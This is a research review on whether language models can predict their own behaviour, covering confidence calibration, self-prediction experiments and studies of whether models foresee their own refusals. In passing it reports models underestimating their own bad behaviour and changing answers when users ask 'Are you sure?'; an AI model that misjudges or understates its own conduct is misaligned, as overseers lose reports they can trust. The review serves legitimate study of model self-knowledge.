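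Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn how well they do on particular topics, which an outsider could also learn from their results, and how to judge the consistency of their own answers, which works on any topic. The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and this ability carried over mainly to questions similar to those in training.

This is somewhat encouraging for transfer, because a model that predicts how concentrated its answers will be is already doing a modest form of self-prediction. Questions that look hard to every model probably also make every model's answers more varied, so a shared sense of difficulty could explain part of the result. But concentration alone is little help in predicting conduct. A model with a consistency of 0.9 on a request about explosives could refuse almost every time or comply almost every time.

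Asking a model to check its answer doesn't reliably catch firmly held errors. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models judge their own answers on two benchmarks and compared these judgments with a confidence score based on the probability of each answer's text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, self-checking had an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.56 for the probability score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model's AUROC was 0.67 with self-checking and 0.59 with the probability score. For the smallest model, self-checking lowered it from 0.56 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Phalod cautions that the benchmarks differ in other ways, so misconceptions may not fully explain the gap.

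### How far the training spreads

Training a model on one way of expressing confidence about facts can fail to improve even another way of expressing it. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many agreed. They then looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement and used that accuracy as the target confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, eight matching answers out of ten might mean a target of only 35%, because the model so often repeated the same wrong answer.

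One version of each model learned to rate its confidence in an answer, another learned to compare two questions, and a third learned both. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini then rated its confidence on three benchmarks it had not trained on. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Test | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
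| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Learning to rate confidence improved discrimination on all three new benchmarks, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The average expected calibration error across the three fell by 0.03, compared with 0.57 on new questions from the training benchmarks. The 0.57 drop somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed. The remaining questions were harder, which made the model's initial overconfidence look worse.

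Training the models to compare questions didn't improve their confidence ratings. This training included no confidence figures, so it wouldn't be expected to improve ECE. But a model that had learned which of two questions it was more likely to get right should also have ranked single questions better, and it didn't. Training on confidence ratings didn't improve comparisons either. Training on both tasks improved both models' ratings, though it left Llama slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

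Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version using the raw shares of matching answers as targets, without the correction for accuracy. It ranked right answers above wrong ones just as well, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. The model had therefore mainly learned from the answer key which confidence values to give, while its ranking came from the consistency of its own answers, in line with what Yax and colleagues found.

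Some training does carry over to quite different questions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on mathematics only. The model solved a problem, stated its confidence *p*, and received the reward

$$R = y - (p - y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 30%, its expected reward is 0.09. If it states 90%, its expected reward is −0.27. The reward therefore favors both solving the problem and stating the true probability.

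The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure factual questions, without further training.

| Measure on SimpleQA | Before training | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Right decisions about whether to answer | 14% | 54% |

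For the last row, we assume that the model declines whenever its confidence is below 50%. A decision counts as right if the model gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that can transfer to new domains and doesn't depend on factual knowledge. The rise in AUROC supports this, but the other gains are less impressive than they look. A calibration error of 0.46 suggests that the model still gave about 50% confidence on questions it got right about 6% of the time. A model that declined every question would have made the right decision 94% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested a model trained on the same mathematics for correctness alone, but they took its confidence from the critic, a separate network that estimates the chance of success during training. They don't report the confidence that such a model states on SimpleQA,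 so reinforcement learning on mathematics might account for part of the gain.

The reward may explain why this training transferred further than training did from rating to comparing. The model stated a number in both mathematics and trivia, so only the subject changed. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a related experiment in which training on mathematics helped a model judge conflicting and outdated sources. When old and new evidence disagreed, its average accuracy was 61.5%, 4.2 points above the next best method. In this experiment the kind of judgment also changed, but the target was still correctness.

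### From "I don't know" to "I won't"

Factual confidence is connected to at least one behavior, declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let GPT-4o decline to answer questions and compared several predictors of when it would do so. Confidence derived from the model's token probabilities was the best predictor, even after accounting for question difficulty. If other refusals worked the same way, a model that could access its factual confidence might predict them too.

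But declining for lack of information and refusing a harmful request seem to depend on different things inside the network. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a payphone call. The problem gave the rate after the sixteenth minute but left out the initial rate. Before this training, the models often noticed in their reasoning that the initial rate was missing, then made one up and answered anyway. Li and Gu trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had been told to decline unanswerable questions.

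After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B handled 86% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47%, and the improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. It wrongly declined only about 3% of the answerable questions. The model still refused harmful requests, and Li and Gu found that training changed the network in directions unrelated to those that govern such refusals. A model could therefore become much better at recognizing what it can't answer without learning anything about what it will refuse. However, Li and Gu measured only whether the model refused and didn't ask it to predict its refusals.

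No published study appears to have trained a model's confidence on factual questions and then tested how well it predicts its own refusals or actions. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) treat it as unsettled whether self-monitoring skills are general or specific to a task. Existing results make it plausible that calibration doesn't transfer, but they test this only indirectly.

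### How to test transfer directly

Researchers could run a direct test on one open assistant model, using a set of requests that it sometimes refuses, such as the 300 that Gondil used. They would send each request 20 times to measure how often the model refuses it, and ask the model in separate conversations to predict that rate. They would then fine-tune four copies of the model and repeat both measurements on each.

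| Copy | What it trains on | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Factual questions and answers, with confidence that matches the model's accuracy | Tests for transfer |
| Answers only | The same questions and answers, without confidence | Shows the effect of fine-tuning itself |
| Shuffled | The same questions, answers and confidence figures, with the figures assigned to questions at random | Shows the effect of learning to use lower numbers |
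| Direct | The model's measured refusal rates on other requests | Shows whether the model can learn to predict refusals at all |

Calibration would count as transferring if the calibrated copy were better than the answers-only and shuffled copies at predicting which requests it will refuse. If all three fail but the direct copy succeeds, refusals are predictable and factual training didn't help. If the direct copy fails too, we can't tell from the test whether factual calibration transfers.

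The shuffled copy helps distinguish transfer from a habit of stating lower numbers. Lower numbers would improve the predictions of a model that predicts refusal too often, as Llama 3.1 405B did, and worsen those of a model that already underestimates its bad behavior, which Blandfort and Pawar found to be common. Researchers could also reverse half of the questions, asking "How likely are you to comply?" A model that had only learned to lower its numbers would then give probabilities of refusing and complying that add up to less than 100%.

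Researchers would compare each copy's predictions with its own refusal rates after training, not the original model's. Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest testing both predicted rates and predictions about single requests, because training on one didn't improve the other.

If the calibrated copy did improve, researchers would next test whether it had learned about itself or about which requests models generally refuse. They could give a second model the same factual training and ask it to predict the first model's refusals. The most informative requests would be those that only one of the models refuses, for the same reason that Ashuach and colleagues focused on questions where models disagreed.

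Task success could be tested in the same way, but with several attempts at each task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates recognizing which tasks are hard from recognizing which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong. A single AUROC mixes these two abilities together. Hathidara trained agents on the outcomes of their own attempts and found that they learned mostly to recognize hard tasks. Factual training, if it helped at all, would probably improve this ability first, because confidence on facts also depends heavily on difficulty.

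The refusal experiment would need 6,000 replies from each copy and 6,000 from the original model, or 30,000 in total, which is manageable for a small open model. With 300 requests, a correlation between predicted and actual refusal rates has a standard error of about 0.06, so the test could miss a small improvement. Results would also vary between training runs, so researchers would have to train each copy several times to tell a real improvement from chance variation.

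## Can a model predict its own short answers?

Short answers are the simplest test of self-prediction, since predicting an answer doesn't require knowing whether it is true. The usual method comes from Binder and colleagues' 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still build on the design or dispute it.

### Training a model to predict itself

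Each test starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". The researchers run the model on it and record the answer, such as "Fuji". In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its output would be if it got that prompt. The correct prediction is "u". They ask about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just complete the sentence. They also ask whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the option that brings in more money. The model must predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

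The baseline for these predictions is the accuracy of always guessing the model's most common answer. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, then predicting "even" every time is right 80% of the time, even without looking at the sequence. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline, and GPT-4o's predictions were right 32.6% of the time on average.

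Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples that paired a hypothetical question with the correct prediction, taken from the model's own behavior. They trained on six datasets and tested the same properties on six others. For instance, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be asked the same question about lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets rose to 49.4%.

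Another model trained on the same 30,000 examples might have learned just as much, so the researchers also trained models to predict each other. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Because each model was better at predicting itself than the other model was, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

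In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior after the self-prediction training by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers.

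### Calibration over one's own answers

The model from the earlier example names "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%, so the second letter of its answer is "a" in 70% of runs and "e" in 30%. If it always predicts "a", it will be right 70% of the time, but it will overstate the frequency of "a" by 30 points and understate that of "e" by the same amount. If it predicts "a" in 70% of runs and "e" in the rest, its predictions will be perfectly calibrated, but it will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

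On lists of animals, Llama 70B's mean absolute deviation fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it trained on its own behavior, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answer, so they did not show how often it would give other answers. The improvement held across various properties for GPT-4o and was smaller for Llama.

Unlike in tests of stated confidence, the model never gives a percentage here. It predicts "a" in some runs and "e" in others, and the researchers count how often it predicts each. If the model works out an animal internally and then reads off the second letter, its predictions will vary in the same way as its answers, even if nothing in the network represents the figure of 70%. A model could therefore do well on this test without being able to estimate how likely it is to say "cat".

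### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the trained models do something like this, which they call self-simulation. Given the hypothetical question about the mountain, a model's earlier layers would produce "Fuji", much as they would for the plain prompt, and later layers would pick out the "u". They didn't look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

A network might compute one word internally before it replies, but it can't compose a whole movie review that way. This is consistent with the trained models' failures. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict whether their review of a movie would be positive, what they would name the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its output.

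The self-advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama 70B would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to what overseers care about. After training, Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama showed no sign of private information about when it would change its answer.

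On a broad benchmark of self-knowledge, the trained models improved at predicting their own tokens, which closely resembles the training task, but showed no consistent gain elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar saw a similar pattern when they trained models on records of the models' own behavior. Predictions could improve for the recorded behavior, but the gains didn't transfer broadly to other behaviors.

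*Would this change your answer?* (2026) later repeated the cross-prediction test with a different kind of prediction. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their replies would change if the prompt were different. Both improved substantially on new cases. Each did just as well when trained on the other model's behavior, so another model could learn whatever they had learned.

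### Self-knowledge or similarity?

Similarity between models could also explain why Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it. Two models trained on similar text tend to produce similar words, so each should be fairly good at predicting the other. Llama is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its advantage could be the extreme case of this general pattern.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave each model the beginning of a text and two possible next words, and recorded which word it assigned the higher probability. They then asked the model which word was the better continuation. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities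 of a nearly identical model. The test included some models that differed only in the random seed used to train them.

The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once the researchers adjusted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected. This held for Wikipedia and news text, and for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models can't agree simply because they know the right answer. A test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave the same result. In that test, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

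Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, so their result is compatible with Binder and colleagues' finding that untrained models did poorly. A model can sensibly answer "Which word is a better continuation?" by judging the text, without considering what it would write itself, so the experiment is stronger evidence about judgments of language than about self-prediction. But the point about similarity applies to any cross-prediction test, including Binder and colleagues', which compared models from different companies.

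Evidence from a different task suggests that a model's advantage in describing itself is linked to similarity between the describing model and the one described. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to describe what was happening inside a network. Each model explained itself better than other models did, even more capable ones, and explanations were better when the two models were more similar.

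It may not matter to an overseer which account is right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the conflicting results as showing that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they can use their own learned concepts, and that this requires no awareness of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could do well in Binder and colleagues' test by simulating itself, without a separate process that monitors its internal states. A prediction made by simulation is still useful, but only for behavior the model can simulate before it answers.

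### Newer models without special training

Most deployed models have had no self-prediction training, so their untrained ability matters most in practice. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested how well 15 models predict several aspects of their own behavior, including refusals. In one test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it predicted which of a set of candidate words were on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 63% of the candidates correctly.

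Ezra and colleagues compare this with a guessing baseline of 50%, which is too low. Most of the candidates were not on the lists, so a model that always said no would have scored above 50%. The models instead said yes far too often.

The models did better at ranking four exam questions by how hard they would find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. This task is close to factual confidence, since the right order depended first on whether the model answered correctly and then on how many tokens it used. The correlations between the benchmark's tests were low and often near zero. If confidence about facts carried over to predicting one's own words, the models that ranked questions well should also have predicted their associations well. The low correlations are therefore evidence against transfer, but weak evidence, because the benchmark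 tested only 15 models and counted badly formatted replies as errors.

The researchers also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong. A small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" with the explanation that it might choose Berlin, but it then answered correctly.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results for untrained models. Ten models predicted a particular word of their own reply, such as the second, with accuracies between 38% and 60%. Across the benchmark's tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But that comparison doesn't adjust for similarity between models, and some of the accuracy may come from stock openings, which are easy for any model to guess.

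Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning at length. Its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when asked to decide immediately. The model may really have forecast where its reasoning would lead. But asking it to predict might also have led it to state less extreme probabilities, which would improve its score on dilemmas where it was unsure.

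### Knowing whether you know, and knowing what you will say

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) provides the closest comparison of factual confidence and self-prediction, testing both in the same models. Models can imitate how people talk about confidence, so instead of asking them to describe themselves, Ackerman used two games in which self-knowledge would lead to better choices.

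The games used 447 difficult science questions from GPQA and 500 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, first answered all the questions in an ordinary test. This baseline showed each model's normal answers and which questions it could answer correctly.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the team's right answers. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions that shows how good the teammate is. A model that can tell which questions it can answer will keep those and pass on the rest. Ackerman measured the correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length.

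In the Second Chance Game, the model is given a question from the baseline test, with a message that its earlier answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. The message is the same whether or not the answer was wrong, and the prompt doesn't include that answer. To follow the instruction, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is worded differently. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and the model simply had to choose again. If *c* is the share of answers that change, the score is

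$$\text{Lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

For example, if a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral wording and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. A model that always correctly predicted its earlier answer would score 1.

| | Delegate Game | Second Chance Game |
|---|---|---|
| What the model needs to know | Whether it would answer correctly | Which answer it would give |
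| Best score (perfect is 1) | About 0.3 | About 0.5 |
| Clearest success | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |

Many models showed some ability in the Delegate Game, and newer ones generally did better. Performance did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman could test whether they delegated the questions they had been least sure about in the baseline test. The best model came close to 0.5 on this measure. So the models had a usable signal of their own uncertainty, but they often relied as much or more on how hard a question looked. Some delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever got more questions right than it would have by always answering or always delegating, whichever was better. It gained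 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

The Second Chance Game's results are harder to interpret, because a model could change its answers without knowing what they had been. It might choose at random, pick something implausible, or become more erratic. Ackerman checked 12 models for signs of these strategies on the multiple-choice questions. On the science questions, nine models changed their answers significantly more than they did under the neutral wording, and ten did so on the factual questions. After the checks, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had convincing results on both sets. They tended to switch to their second choice from the baseline test, and their answers didn't become more random.

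All the models were more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it. This doesn't fit simple self-simulation, because a model should find the answers it is surest of the easiest to predict, and so to avoid. The game can't show whether the models failed to recognize their firmest answers or recognized them but were unwilling to choose an option they believed was wrong.

Ackerman concludes that predicting one's answer is a separate skill from judging whether one knows it, and a rarer one. Similarly, people with a name on the tip of their tongue are sure they know it but can't say what it is. The most striking example is GPT-4.1, which, in an interim report on these experiments, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, was surprisingly weak at using its confidence in the Delegate Game compared with GPT-4o, but gave the strongest evidence of anticipating its own answers.

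This is the best evidence so far that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, though it isn't conclusive. Scores in the games also depend on habits that have little to do with self-knowledge. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have, which probably lowered their scores in the Delegate Game. Neither game produces probabilities, so the results can show whether models tell cases apart but not whether their confidence would be calibrated.

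### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can describe well how its answers should be distributed and still answer differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between options with given probabilities, for instance A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate runs, it chose A every time. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

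They measured the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions *p* and *q*:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Always choosing A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives a distance of 0.30. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.03 when GPT-4o described the distribution and 0.52 when it sampled from it. Changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, reduced the distance for sampling only to 0.43.

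Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of three small open models. Average distances were about 0.2 for the base versions and 0.34 to 0.54 for the assistants. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

The prompt contained the target distribution, so the model only had to repeat it to reach 0.03. A test with public-opinion surveys avoids this problem. GPT-4o's direct estimates of how people had answered 100 questions were off by 0.22 on average. When it instead answered as 100 different people and the researchers pooled its replies, the error was 0.46. The direct estimates therefore contained information about people's views that the pooled replies did not reflect.

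Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it picked 42 in 78% of runs. They didn't ask it to predict its choice, but if it had based a prediction on the instruction, it would have given 42 a probability of 1%. If it had instead simulated one answer, as Binder and colleagues suggest their trained models do, it might well have arrived at 42. So a model might predict its short answers better when it names one likely answer than when it states a percentage, although most tests of factual calibration use stated percentages.

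Developers can also close the gap from the other side, by training the model to behave as it says. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with a small Qwen model that put a probability of 0.678 on heads for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. During training, they sampled a group of answers to each prompt and gave answer *x<sub>i</sub>* the reward

$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\bigr),$$

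where *q* is the target probability of that answer and *p̂<sub>−i</sub>* is its share among the other answers in the group. If 68% of the others are heads, another heads earns about −1.35 and a tails about +1.35, so the model shifts toward tails. After training, it put a probability of 0.041 on heads, which is far closer to the target but still eight times too high.

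## Can a model predict when it will refuse?

A refusal should be among the easiest things for a model to predict about itself. The outcome is close to a yes or no, the first sentence of the reply usually reveals it, and the model doesn't need to know any outside fact. Gondil's experiment, the main test of this, produced some of the best results in the literature on self-prediction.

### How well four models did

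Gondil assembled 300 requests, 30 on each of ten topics such as weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm and fraud. Each topic covered five levels of harm, with ten requests at the middle level and five at each of the others. The most harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public set of overtly harmful instructions. Every model received 900 cases, and Llama also received some extra variants.

Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, rated its confidence, and rated how harmful the request was from 1 to 5. The model also replied to the request in a fresh conversation, and a language model then classified the reply as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

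| Model | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.216 |

Sonnet 4.5 has a lower ECE than any assistant in the factual tests described earlier, but a low ECE is easier to get here. A model that always claimed complete certainty would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 0.043 that way. All four models have ECEs within about three points of their error rates, so the differences in calibration seem to come mostly from how often the models were right, and much less from how well they adjusted their confidence.

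### Sensitivity and bias

Gondil separates two reasons why a model might predict badly, using measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted. A false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. If *H* is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted and *F* is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal, then

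$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and guessing gives 0. Bias, *c*, is negative if the model leans toward predicting refusal and positive if it leans toward predicting that it will answer.

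All four models had a *d′* between 2.4 and 3.5. If the evidence for refusal follows two normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, these values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99. In the factual tests, no assistant's stated confidence had an AUROC close to that.

Llama had a *d′* of 3.29 and a *c* of −0.86. Solving the two equations gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(H) = \frac{3.29}{2} + 0.86 \approx 2.51, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(F) = -\frac{3.29}{2} + 0.86 \approx -0.79,$$

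so *H* is about 99% and *F* about 22%. Llama foresaw nearly every refusal, but it also predicted refusal for more than a fifth of the requests it went on to answer. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have had 95% hits and 5% false alarms, and its accuracy would have been 95%, almost level with Sonnet 4.5. Its problem was where it drew the line.

These rates and the 80.0% accuracy imply that Llama refused only about 8% of the requests but predicted refusal for about 28%. Someone who always predicted that it would answer would have been right about 92% of the time, so Llama's raw predictions were less accurate than a constant guess, even though its discrimination was excellent. I'd treat the 8% with some caution, because it is surprisingly low for a set in which a sixth of the requests came from AdvBench, and the published figures may not all be based on the same count of refusals.

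### Where prediction breaks down

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on difficult cases, because many requests are easy. A forecaster who predicted every request correctly at four harm levels and tossed a coin for each of the 50 requests at the fifth would score 92%. In Gondil's data, the errors were concentrated on requests labeled "likely harmful", and weapons was the hardest topic. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

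That range looks poor next to a simple baseline. If a model refused some but not all of a request's three wordings, it refused either one or two, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right 67% of the time. But some of these outcomes may depend on chance, and then no forecaster could do much better. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how much chance matters for a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by sending it 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts.

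Newer models may be more consistent when a request is repeated, although it is hard to say by how much. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took requests that six production models had refused once, excluded the plainly harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times. Under a strict rule that set aside replies on which two judges disagreed, the share of requests with mixed results ranged from 1.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Under a more permissive rule, the range was 22% to 34%, because the judges disagreed most about borderline replies. Gondil collected only one reply per wording, so we can't tell from that data how many errors on mixed requests a better forecaster could have avoided.

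Wrong predictions would matter less if models were unsure of them. For the well-calibrated models, keeping only high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 98.3%, which could help a developer who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. The same filter would have done little for GPT-5.2, which made about 100 errors in 900 cases, 80% of them with the highest confidence.

### What counts as a refusal

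Some of GPT-5.2's errors may arise because it and the judge define "refuse" differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much safe help as it can instead of choosing between full help and none. When a question could serve good or bad ends, such a model often gives a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. If GPT-5.2 behaves similarly, it could predict its reply exactly and still be marked wrong, because it would count the reply as an answer and the judge would count it as a partial refusal.

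How refusal is defined can change the measured rate by more than the differences between Gondil's models. A second benchmark named *RefusalBench* (2026), unrelated to the one by Muhamed and colleagues, tested leading models on biology research prompts. The refusal rate was 30.2% counting only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when partial answers and replies that didn't respond to the prompt were included. A model that predicted a 30% chance of refusal would be about right on average under the first definition and about 17 points too low under the second.

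The models' order changed when Gondil applied a stricter definition of refusal, so the ranking in the table above doesn't reliably show which model predicts its own refusals best. Gondil also groups requests by how each model behaved, but the description of Llama's groups is inconsistent with the paper's definition of the ground truth. Llama's high *d′* and strong bias toward predicting refusal are probably real, but the breakdown of its errors by group is weak evidence.

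Models can also fail to recognize a refusal after writing it. In *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, the model judged 600 of its own finished replies and missed 48.9% of the refusals. A fast classification component of the same system identified refusals with 96.5% accuracy from the same text, including replies that declined the request and then explained something related. The test required no prediction, so the misses must come from how the model judged the text. A prediction study could reduce this problem by defining refusal in the prompt and asking the model to choose among the judge's four categories.

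### Knowledge of itself or of the request?

Any reader can see that an assistant would probably refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, without knowing which assistant will get it. Gondil had no cross-prediction control, so the study can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 predicts its own refusals better than GPT-5.2 would predict them. The prompt may also have encouraged the model to judge how harmful the request was and report that judgment as a forecast. The model gave its harm rating after its prediction, but the prompt announced both questions together.

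Outside classifiers can predict refusals from the request alone. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, collected ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 questions from Quora and trained small text classifiers to predict which ones it would refuse. On 985 other hand-labeled questions, the best classifier was right 76% of the time. The sample's makeup suggests that ChatGPT answered about 69% of such questions, so the classifier beat always predicting an answer by only about seven percentage points. A method that mostly counts words reached 74% by picking up on names of controversial figures, plural names of groups and insulting adjectives.

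This 76% isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 95.7%, because Quora questions are rarely at the extremes of harm, where many of Gondil's requests were. We also don't know what a modern classifier trained on each model's refusals would score on Gondil's 300 requests. That would be easy to test, and without the result we don't know how much of the 95.7% takes self-knowledge to explain.

Before a model replies, its internal activity already contains the information it would need to predict a refusal. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. They told the model to refuse malicious requests and gave it prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold chosen on separate data. It made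 predictions for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct.

The same method failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge it would need. Since a refusal depends only on the model's own behavior, a model could be better calibrated about refusals than about trivia. But the probe may have detected only that a request was malicious, which the model was instructed to act on. The probe also reads the model's internal activity directly, so its success doesn't show that the model can use that activity to predict its refusals when asked.

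In Gondil's study, Llama predicted refusal more than three times as often as it refused. This suggests that it wasn't simulating the start of its reply, because a simulation should have shown that it was about to comply. The errors fit a model that ranks requests by how likely a refusal seems, then sets the cutoff where a stricter assistant would. Moran and Whiting found a similar pattern in models' confidence about facts.

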